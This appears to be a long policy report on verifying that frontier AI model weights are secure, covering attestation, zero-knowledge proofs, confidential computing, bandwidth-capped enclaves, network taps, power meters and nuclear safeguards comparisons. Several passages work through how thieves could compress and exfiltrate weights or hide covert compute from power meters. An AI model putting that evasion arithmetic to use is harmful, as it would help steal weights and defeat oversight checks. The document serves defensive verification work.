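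For SL4 and SL5, RAND proposes generating the key inside the trusted execution environment and keeping it there, so that no employee holds it. This is awkward to engineer because some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the key exists only in the memory of a machine that has to stay switched on. The weights also exist before they are encrypted. Unless training takes place in such an environment, the developer has to destroy the original file, and attestation can't show that nobody kept a copy.

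### Binding a developer to a file

Hashes are useful even without special chips. A developer that publishes the hash of a weight file commits itself to that file. It can't later pass off a different file as the original, because nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. The hash is only 64 characters long in a common format, and nobody can work back from it to the weights. If a file is short or predictable, an outsider could hash every likely version and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

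A refinement called a Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one part of the file without revealing the rest. The developer cuts the 810-gigabyte file into 810,000 pieces of one megabyte, hashes each piece, hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The tree has 20 levels because 810,000 is between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰. To prove that a piece belongs to the committed file, the developer shows the piece and 20 hashes totaling 640 bytes.

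Software for signing models exists. NVIDIA describes a format in which a list gives the hash of every file in the release, and one signature covers the whole list. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that developers rarely bind claims about a model's data, build environment or security scans cryptographically to its files. They propose a gate that checks such evidence before a file enters a trusted system. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force that would cover signed weights, attested deployments and signed outputs, but it is one person's proposal and has no status as a standard.

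Attestation mainly helps an auditor check whether a company still runs the model the auditor examined. If the auditor records the model's hash during an examination in March, an attestation in August can show whether the company is running the same file.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their price

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind friend has a red ball and a green ball and thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who sees no difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

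For a model, the statement might be "I know a set of weights *w* such that H(*w*) = *c* and running the network with *w* on input *x* gives *y*." The verifier knows the published hash *c*, the input *x* and the output *y*, but never sees *w*. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer.

The difficulty is that proofs take a long time to compute. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) collects figures for existing systems. ZKML takes about an hour to prove an answer from a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. The fastest system, zkLLM, takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a text through a model with 13 billion weights. A modern AI chip can typically run the pass itself in about a second. If the proving time grew in proportion to model size, a pass through a model with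 405 billion weights would take almost eight hours to prove. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a light form of retraining on a model with 13 billion weights.

These systems also verify a slightly different computation from the one the chip ran. They require exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results at each step, so the developer first has to convert the model to fixed-point numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the difference acceptable for checking answers but not for checking training.

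Proofs are becoming easier to produce, though. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is an account of a May meeting that the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted for more than 100 specialists. It describes rapid progress over the previous two years and calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Sampling could cut the cost of checking training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer publish a hash of its architecture, training data and starting weights before training begins:

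H(H(architecture) ‖ root of the data ‖ root of the starting weights)

During training, the chips would also hash intermediate results at every step. An auditor would later choose steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove in zero knowledge that the results match the published hashes. The paper estimates that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training.

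The new figure excludes the overhead of producing the proofs, which nobody has measured on a full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Both matter for today's best models.

The design also needs an auditor's device on the network cables between servers, to connect the published hashes to the machines. Cryptography can check whether the hashes are consistent with one another, but without independent monitoring, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never happened.

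The same limit applies to security claims. A developer could, in principle, prove that a hidden list of people with access to the weights has no more than 50 names, and that each name carries a valid signature from the vetting office. The verifier could check these rules without learning the names of people who might be bribed, so the proof would protect the security plan as well as the weights. But the proof would remain valid if the actual access controls used a different list, or if the vetting office signed for everyone who asked. A developer could also prove properties of a secret configuration file, but could not prove that the file was in use unless an attested machine reported its hash. No proof of this kind could show that nobody has left with a copy of the weights on a disk. The zero-knowledge tests that physicists have proposed for nuclear warheads differ because they measure an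 object, whereas proofs about models start from data that the developer supplies.

### Knowing which model is running

Much of the current research aims to prove which model is running, but that does not prove the model is well guarded. Participants at the AViD workshop paid particular attention to proving which version of a model produced an answer, and according to the account of the meeting, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Such proof would help a customer confirm that the model on the server is the one outside evaluators tested, and help a developer notice if an insider had tampered with a model in use.

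A zero-knowledge proof about a model's weights provides almost no evidence that they haven't been stolen. A stolen copy has the same hash as the original, so a thief could produce an equally good proof. The developer's own proofs would look the same after the theft as before.

Attestation with key release does better, since it restricts where a particular encrypted file can be decrypted. A verifier who has checked the software and knows that nobody holds the key outside the protected environment has good evidence that this control is working, but that evidence covers only one route to one copy of the weights.

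### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE published an open specification for this kind of control, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers who deliver a model to a customer's own data centre and want to stop the customer from copying it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE describes its purpose as protecting "the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer's data.

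The manifest is a small file that travels with the model. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker then challenges the machine, compares its report with the manifest, and releases the key if they match. Permission expires, so the serving machine must renew it on a schedule. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and erase its key.

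OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The demonstration that the public can run uses no model or protected hardware. A single Python program simulates both the broker and the server, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. In Siddique's trial, the broker released the placeholder when the program presented an approved measurement and withheld it when the program presented an altered one.

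The test suite has the same limits. All 91 cases pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Siddique calls the result a self-test and says it is no substitute for independent certification. So the public evidence shows that the broker's logic follows its own rules, but not whether a particular machine protects the weights. Finding that out requires testing the machine, and even then, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the chip or from an attacker who extracted the chip's signing key.

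The manifest also serves a different purpose from outside verification. The developer sets the conditions and checks whether the customer's machine meets them, while the original weights stay with the developer under whatever protection it chooses. Requiring a second signature could still be useful. If a regulator, or a body that two governments trusted, acted as custodian, the developer could not change the approved software alone. OPAQUE designed the custodian role for commercial deals, and a government version would need rules about who may refuse to sign and what happens when an urgent software fix is waiting for a signature.

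### Who uses confidential computing now

According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta were all running AI services in protected environments by December 2025. These services are mainly meant to keep users' data private. The essay gave a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch one by mid-2027.

OpenAI has since moved in that direction. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company began a trial with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026, after previewing the service in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, announced an encrypted version of its hosting product in September. Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or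 export data. Doing so would meet one of the hardest conditions for useful attestation.

These services provide little evidence about the safety of the weights. Cohere's *Security Model* lists who can't read a customer's prompts and answers, including the company that supplies the computers. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes the goal as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI". Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting data and protecting the model as independent aims that need separate designs. A company could give its customers complete privacy and still keep a readable copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

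The two aims can reinforce each other, because if the weights can be read only inside the environment that guards customers' prompts, a thief has to break the same protection to steal either. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists the security of model weights as one of two reasons for the company's research. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to live services. None of these companies has published attestations that would let an outsider check how it protects the weights of its most capable models.

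Smaller providers offer more evidence, though for models whose weights are already public. Phala's *Private Inference* lists large Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that attested providers handle at most 0.5 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

Companies have already made mistakes in using this technology. Miller describes November breaches at two providers. One had left a server in a development mode that bypassed the protection, and the other ran flawed software inside the protected environment. Outside reviewers had noticed part of the second provider's flaw in August because it published its code and attestations, but they missed the steps that the attacker later used. Four volunteer reviews of another service, including Miller's own, overlooked a separate weakness. Public evidence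 gave outsiders a chance to find these problems that a closed system would not have given them, but someone competent still had to examine the evidence.

### Too many chips, too many kinds of chip

Confidential computing is harder for the largest models because they must be spread across many chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the 810-gigabyte file takes at least 11 of them. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so the connections between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those connections out of their design guide. The AViD account judged in May that current confidential computing was typically unsuitable for training or running the most powerful models at scale, since their weights fill several terabytes. The large open models on Phala's list suggest that the size limit is rising, but serving a small share of the market is much easier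 than running a leading developer's whole business.

Developers also use many kinds of chip. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, and Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing at the time of writing. The weights are only as safe as the least secure chip that handles them, so a verifier would need an attestation from every type. Gekker and colleagues report that the industry has no common format for attestations, so each type needs its own checking software.

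Most work so far concerns finished models, which leaves training as a further gap. Gekker and colleagues point out that the training system holds equally sensitive material, including partly trained copies of the weights.

### A module built to hold weights

Confidential computing adds protection to general-purpose chips. Gekker and colleagues count dozens of components in even the most advanced installations, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. They propose instead a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and runs the model without the weights ever leaving it. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in devices that work this way, but the weight module would be far more complicated because it has to contain a full AI processor.

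The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. It would accept a question, run the model and return an answer. One region of its memory would hold the weights, which the owner could write only once. Another would hold questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits would connect the two regions and prevent the weights from leaving the module. An independent monitor on the chip would raise an alarm at any unpermitted operation. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase its secrets.

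Such a device would make a verifier's job easier. A device that permits only a handful of operations may be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it never leaks, which they have little hope of doing for a modern graphics chip with billions of transistors. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module could support agreements between states for this reason. The verifier would mainly have to confirm that a module is genuine, that its design matches the one experts have checked, and that the weights went into it.

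Nobody has built such a module. Firms that specialise in tamper resistance estimate that protection against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years from production. They want to keep the slowdown it causes to a model below 10 per cent. Security updates are also a problem, because new firmware changes the measurements that verifiers rely on, but flaws in a device that accepts no updates can't be fixed.

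Even a perfect module must return answers, so it can't rule out distillation. Gekker and colleagues propose limiting the detail in each answer, adding small random errors and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Banks' key-holding devices are based on decades of research into which operations are safe to allow, and no comparable research exists for AI models.

Whoever controls the keys behind the attestations can decide which devices count as genuine, so the decision about who controls them can't wait until the engineering is finished. The manufacturer usually controls the keys on today's chips, but Gekker and colleagues think the module may need a different arrangement. In an agreement between the United States and China, neither government is likely to accept a module if a company in the other country can certify a counterfeit as genuine.

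## The view that only outside limits and measurements can be trusted

A verifier that trusts neither country's chips can still examine the building that houses them. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data centre only if someone carries them out or they travel over the network connection. If the building has few outgoing data connections and each has low bandwidth, sending out terabytes takes a long time, even if a thief fully controls the computers inside.

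Supporters of this view think a verifier should rely only on limits it sets and measurements it takes itself, mainly because walls and cables are much simpler than chips. An inspector can follow a cable from end to end, but nobody can inspect a modern processor closely enough to rule out a backdoor. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, cites an experiment in which researchers built a backdoor into a chip without adding any circuitry, by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon. The change would have been very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

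A limit on outgoing data also works against attacks nobody foresaw. A red team tests the methods it can think of, but a line that can carry only one megabit per second holds a hacker to that rate even if they exploit an unknown software flaw.

Weights suit this approach because they are very large. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) contrasts them with the smaller secrets that defenders usually have to protect, such as source code and emails. The know-how behind a model is also small, so a limit that protects the weights does little to protect a training method.

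Anthropic already uses this idea. Its May 2025 announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes preliminary limits on the rate of traffic leaving the systems that hold its model weights. The company's security systems can block traffic that looks unusual, and it hopes eventually to set the limit so low that it would very probably detect a theft before it was complete. The announcement does not give the rate.

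### The enclave and its cap

The draft SL5 standard designs a whole site around such a limit. Researchers do most of their work on an isolated network, which may link several buildings, including offices, over encrypted lines. Training the model, running it to answer questions and any other work that has to read the weights stay in weight enclaves inside this network, each within a single building. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming in the enclaves, so engineers can't type commands at a terminal there.

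Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, and the limit is meant to hold even if every alarm fails. The draft leaves each company to choose the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so a verifier has to ask for both the limit and the reasoning behind it. Data too large to send over this connection has to leave on encrypted disks. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the enclave needs to send, and it calls for other controls where they are not.

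### Testing the cap without reading the traffic

An inspector would start at the enclave's walls, checking that every cable entering it appears on the construction drawings and that all the cables on the drawings lead where they show. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites during construction to check for hidden rooms and pipes. An early visit matters for cables too, because a finished wall can hide a fibre that an inspector could easily have seen during construction.

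The inspector next checks what enforces the limit, because if software slows down a fast connection, an administrator can speed it up again. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests building only fixed-capacity connections. An inspector can confirm the type of hardware at each end of such a connection without seeing any of the developer's data.

The inspector can then measure the line's speed. During a maintenance break, the developer unplugs the enclave, and the inspector connects a device that sends random numbers as fast as possible. A counter at the other end records how many bits arrive. Over an hour, a line capped at one megabit per second should deliver no more than 450 megabytes. The inspector supplied all the data, so the test exposes none of the developer's secrets.

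A sealed counter could stay on the line afterwards and record only the running total. Inspectors would need to check the seal, much as they check seals and cameras in nuclear plants, and both sides would have to trust the counter. A rival could still use the total to estimate how heavily the developer uses the model.

The counter can also provide rare evidence that no theft has occurred. If the smallest useful copy of a model is 20 gigabytes and only 5 gigabytes have left the enclave since training began, nobody can have taken a useful copy over that line. But a busy line capped at one megabit per second would pass 20 gigabytes in less than two days, so this argument works only for an enclave that sends out very little.

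### How long the weights would take to leave

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the file ÷ (compression × combined speed of the exits)

Without compression, transferring the file out takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second and about 185 days at one megabit per second. Developers often store models at lower precision to make them cheaper to run, but a thief can compress them much more heavily and repair the damage later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put the achievable compression at 16-fold to 100-fold.

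| Exits | No compression | 16-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| One line at 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days |
| Four lines at 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 2.9 days | 11 hours |
| One line at 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 3.2 years | 185 days |

Brown and colleagues demonstrated the 16-fold figure on a model with only 1.5 billion weights. Their other measurements suggest that larger models compress even better, so a cautious developer should plan for the right-hand column. For the theft to still take 185 days, the developer would have to reduce the line's speed to 10 kilobits per second.

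A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so a theft that lasts *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 1 per cent, a theft lasting 185 days succeeds about 16 per cent of the time, and one lasting 11.6 days succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. By shortening the theft, compression therefore makes it much more likely to succeed over the same connection.

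*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks by how much time they leave for a response. A very fast leak ends before anyone can react, while a leak over days or weeks gives the security team a chance to respond. If a leak takes months or years, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. But a theft that takes 185 days would still benefit the thief if the model stays valuable for longer than that.

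A forgotten line with no cap does more damage than an extra capped one. If somebody leaves a single uncapped gigabit line connected beside the capped one, sending out the uncompressed file again takes 4.4 hours. Even a perfect test of one line therefore shows very little until somebody has searched for others.

Data carried out on disks can bypass the cap, since 2 terabytes fit on one small drive. The draft SL5 standard requires disks for large transfers. A courier who carries out a 2-terabyte disk each day moves as much data as a line running at 185 megabits per second. Encryption protects the disk only if the thief can't get the key, so disks leaving through the loading door need at least as much scrutiny as data leaving over the cable. Greenblatt accepts that physical theft would remain possible but argues that forcing thieves to attempt it would be a big gain.

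### Serving customers through a narrow line

A company with millions of customers can't send its answers through an arbitrarily slow connection. Greenblatt cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 133 billion tokens, or 1.5 million per second.

If all the answers left through one exit as plain text, at about 32 bits per token, they would need 49 megabits per second. A thief who took over the whole line could remove the 2 terabytes of weights in under four days. Chat services usually send each token separately as the model produces it, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that this adds about 200 bytes of overhead per token. The same answers would then need about 2.5 gigabits per second, enough to remove the weights in less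 than two hours.

Supporters reply that developers could send far less data. Text is predictable, so a second, less valuable model outside the enclave can guess most of an answer. The enclave then needs to send only the corrections. An experiment in Greenblatt's post compressed answers from small models to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, Altman's figure is equivalent to 1.5 megabits per second, and sending 2 terabytes out of the enclave at that rate would take about 120 days.

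*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) takes this further. The most capable model would stay behind the strictest limit. A weaker model would ask it questions, get very short answers, and write the full text for the customer. This could work well for text, but images, speech and video take up much more data.

Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful line of defence, but later became somewhat less hopeful because developers had started to favour smaller models. Thieves could send a 100-gigabyte model out over a one-megabit-per-second line in a little over nine days, even without compressing it. But newer models do much of their reasoning in text that customers don't need to see, so this text doesn't have to be sent out.

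The objection is weaker for the models the SL5 draft mainly addresses. A company that uses a model to automate its own research does not need to send the model's answers to the public. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that such a model could send out short research plans for less capable models to carry out elsewhere on the network.

### Training across several sites

Tight limits on outgoing bandwidth also make it harder for a company to train a model across several buildings. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself, and at one megabit per second a single 2-terabyte update would take half a year. The draft SL5 standard forbids direct network links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training across sites or force companies to do it very differently. They speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day by disk.

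They leave the question open because they are not sure that any encrypted long-distance line would withstand a top state attacker. If experts decided that such lines were safe enough, two buildings could act as one enclave, but inspectors would then have to protect the cable between them as well as the walls. Until then, a company that accepts the cap has to fit each of its largest training runs into one building, while its rivals might spread theirs across several.

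Two governments might both welcome slow data connections, which could help enforce limits on training and prevent the theft of model weights. Scher and Thiergart propose slow connections between small groups of chips to enforce training limits. If each exchange of updates took ten hours, that might be enough to discourage a forbidden training run. Stopping theft requires much slower connections, but an inspector can physically check the speed limit in both cases.

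### Measuring what happens inside

A cap limits how much data can leave a building, but it doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. An agreement between states would also need some evidence of that, because a government could run a forbidden copy of a model in a building where every outgoing connection is capped. The table compares the main proposals for measuring activity from outside the chips.

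| Method | What it measures | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Fingerprints of the data crossing a cable | When and how much the site communicates; far more if the device is dishonest | Detailed designs and a software simulation |
| Recomputation | Whether sampled outputs match the declared model and inputs | Customers' data and the weights, unless the check runs in a sealed facility | Tests on open models |
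| Power meter | Roughly how much computation ran | How busy the chips are and the rhythm of the work | Laboratory measurements |
| Magnetic, heat or sound sensor | Physical traces of the chips' activity | Possibly the model's architecture | Early research |
| Memory challenge | Whether a machine holds particular data | Very little if the answers are hashes | Early research |
| Proof of erasure | Whether random data fills a machine's memory | Almost nothing | First experiments |

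Baker and colleagues count network taps and analogue sensors as two of six largely independent layers of verification. Both could be added to existing chips, but building trustworthy features into the chips themselves might mean replacing them. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The measuring devices create a new risk, because a tap built by a rival could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design, scan every device, take apart a random sample and physically limit what each device can transmit. Warhead inspectors have struggled for decades with whether rivals can trust an instrument they build together.

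### Network taps and recomputation

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world.

Each tap would hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the developer kept the original data. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random and ask the developer to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, which would check the data and report only whether it complied. A glass splitter on the verifier's line would give the developer a copy of everything the tap sends, so the developer could check that only hashes leave. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

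Sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time, regardless of total traffic.

But a tap only records traffic and does not slow it. A typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 gigabits per second, which would carry 2 terabytes out in under three minutes. The verifier might find the theft in the records a week later, when nobody could get the copy back. Taps are therefore better at deterring a government that fears exposure than at stopping an outside thief, who may not fear it.

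Model outputs can carry information out, so researchers propose recomputing a random sample of them to check that the declared model produced them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this could increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested their method on open models with up to 30 billion weights.

An honest recomputation doesn't always match the original result exactly, because chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. A verifier can either tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or require the developer to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that such records would be enough to reproduce the result exactly.

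Verification also requires rerunning the model without disclosing its weights. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes several ways to do this. The developer could rerun the model inside an enclosure controlled by the verifier, the verifier could rerun it inside one controlled by the developer, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof. So far, there is only a sketch of a plan for a prototype.

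When a check fails, the parties still have to work out why. The cause might be cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. According to the system overview, cheats could pass off violations as faults if the verifier is too forgiving, but a verifier that is too strict could raise false alarms that destroy the agreement.

### What a power meter can show

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on a data centre's power supply should show the most computing that could be going on inside. But the energy per operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls and a verifier can't see from the meter.

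Imagine a declared job that could honestly use anywhere from 60 to 100 units of energy. If the developer completes it with 60, it can spend the other 40 on secret work, and the meter will still show a plausible total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turn this into a formula. As a share of the machine's capacity, the energy budget allows hidden work of at most:

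[*h* × (*r*high − *r*low) + *s*] ÷ *r*hidden

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared job uses, *r*high and *r*low are the most and least energy that one of its operations could take, and *r*hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. The uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, spread over the machine's capacity, is *s*. With invented values of 0.5 for *h*, 1.5 for *r*high, 1.0 for *r*low, 0.5 for *r*hidden and 0.05 for *s*, the result is 0.6, which means the meter could miss secret work equal to 60 per cent of the machine's capacity.

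The hidden work must also fit into the time left over. If the declared job takes half the time and hidden operations run twice as fast in a simpler number format, the remaining half allows as many hidden operations as a full period at ordinary speed. The smaller of the two limits applies.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The strictest extra checks, which included rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions, lowered the limit to 0.059. That would still allow about 5,900 chips' worth of hidden work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

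Copying a file takes very little energy, so a power meter would not detect the theft of model weights. For weight security, the meter is mainly useful for helping to check that a host government isn't running a secret copy on chips it has declared.

More detailed sensors reveal more to both verifiers and spies. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's architecture from a graphics chip's magnetic field. The draft SL5 standard calls for radio shielding and conditioned power lines to prevent this kind of eavesdropping. A verifier's sensor would have to sit inside that shielding, and its cable would need inspecting because data could leave through it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the coarseness of analogue measurements can be an advantage because it limits how many commercial secrets they reveal.

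### Questions about a machine's memory

Memory tests are meant to show what a computer is holding in memory. In a challenge-response test, the verifier asks for a hash of the data at randomly chosen places in memory and sets a short deadline. A machine that already holds the data can respond at once, but one that has to fetch it from a disk or another building will miss the deadline.

A proof of erasure uses the same method to show that a machine has nothing else in its memory. The verifier fills the whole memory with random numbers, which nobody can compress, and then asks for samples of them. If the machine has kept 1 per cent of its space for something else, each sample has a 1 per cent chance of hitting missing data, so 300 samples would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. This would be useful before a server leaves an enclave for repair, or when two governments agree to delete a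 model.

The system overview estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of AI servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their built-in disks hours. The servers can't do anything else in the meantime. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments, but according to the overview, there is no known demonstration that could distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network. A verifier could avoid this problem by unplugging the server first.

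Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the machine the verifier tested, and only the memory the verifier knows about. It would not detect a second copy of the weights stored on a separate disk.

### From designs to working equipment

Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their tap within a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the salaries. However, their software simulation handled only 39 megabits per second. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work.

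*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would need simple, specialised devices in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse the evidence without exposing secrets.

The number of devices needed may be a bigger problem than their design. To keep errors small, a verifier might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices in total. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues therefore think that measurements from outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. Weight security can tolerate less undeclared hardware, because one undeclared disk can hold the whole model.

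The plans also depend on people. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards will stop data from bypassing the tap by another cable, a radio or a courier, and the system overview calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the building and every device they touch. Under these plans, a verifier can avoid trusting the developer's staff and chips, but it must put its own inspectors close to both.

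## The view that nuclear safeguards do not fit something that can be copied

A data centre with guards at the doors and taps on the cables would start to resemble the nuclear plants that the IAEA has inspected for decades, but sceptics think the resemblance is misleading. An IAEA inspector who has doubts about a store of plutonium can go back and weigh it. A similar check on a developer's model weights could miss a theft, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. How much this difference matters depends on how far the nuclear system relies on weighing.

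### How the IAEA checks a nuclear plant

Most states must declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check these declarations by measuring material on site, comparing buildings with their plans and leaving surveillance equipment behind. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and reached conclusions about 175 of them.

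Nuclear safeguards start before any material arrives at a plant. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a state must send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors later compare the finished building with the plans, and they keep the right to do so until they have confirmed that the plant can no longer handle nuclear material. They also list the equipment essential to running the plant.

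The inspectors then divide the plant into material balance areas and measure what enters and leaves each one. If one step in the process involves a commercial secret, the state can ask for a separate area around that step.

Seals and cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces explicit provisions for both to the agreements that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. A simple seal has unique markings and cannot be reused once opened. An electronic seal monitors a loop of wire or optical fibre and logs every opening. Inspectors can seal a reactor's core and leave the fuel inside uncounted until the operator next opens it.

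Inspectors also wipe surfaces with very clean cloths, which laboratories search for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These particles can reveal past as well as present work.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA sets goals for how much missing material its checks should detect and how quickly. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time limits roughly match how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The table combines amounts and conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the standard time limits from the 2001 edition. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

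| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 days to 3 weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | One month |
| Either material in spent fuel | Same amounts | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

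The IAEA may relax the time limits for a state once it has concluded that the state has no secret nuclear material or activities, but it still applies the strict limits elsewhere. An IAEA report on Iran (2025) mentions a July letter reminding the government of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. Some critics consider the amounts far too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut them to about an eighth for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which would lower the plutonium amount to 1 kg.

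### A balance that does not quite close

Imagine a plant that makes plutonium fuel. It starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 195 kg, so it should have 55 kg left. When the staff measure the stock at the end of the year, they find 52.5 kg. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (starting stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

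MUF = (50 + 200 − 195) − 52.5 = 2.5 kg

Plutonium can be unaccounted for without having been stolen, because some of it sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. At a plant that only stores complete fuel assemblies, the staff can count them, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. At a plant that handles powder or liquid, the IAEA expects some MUF.

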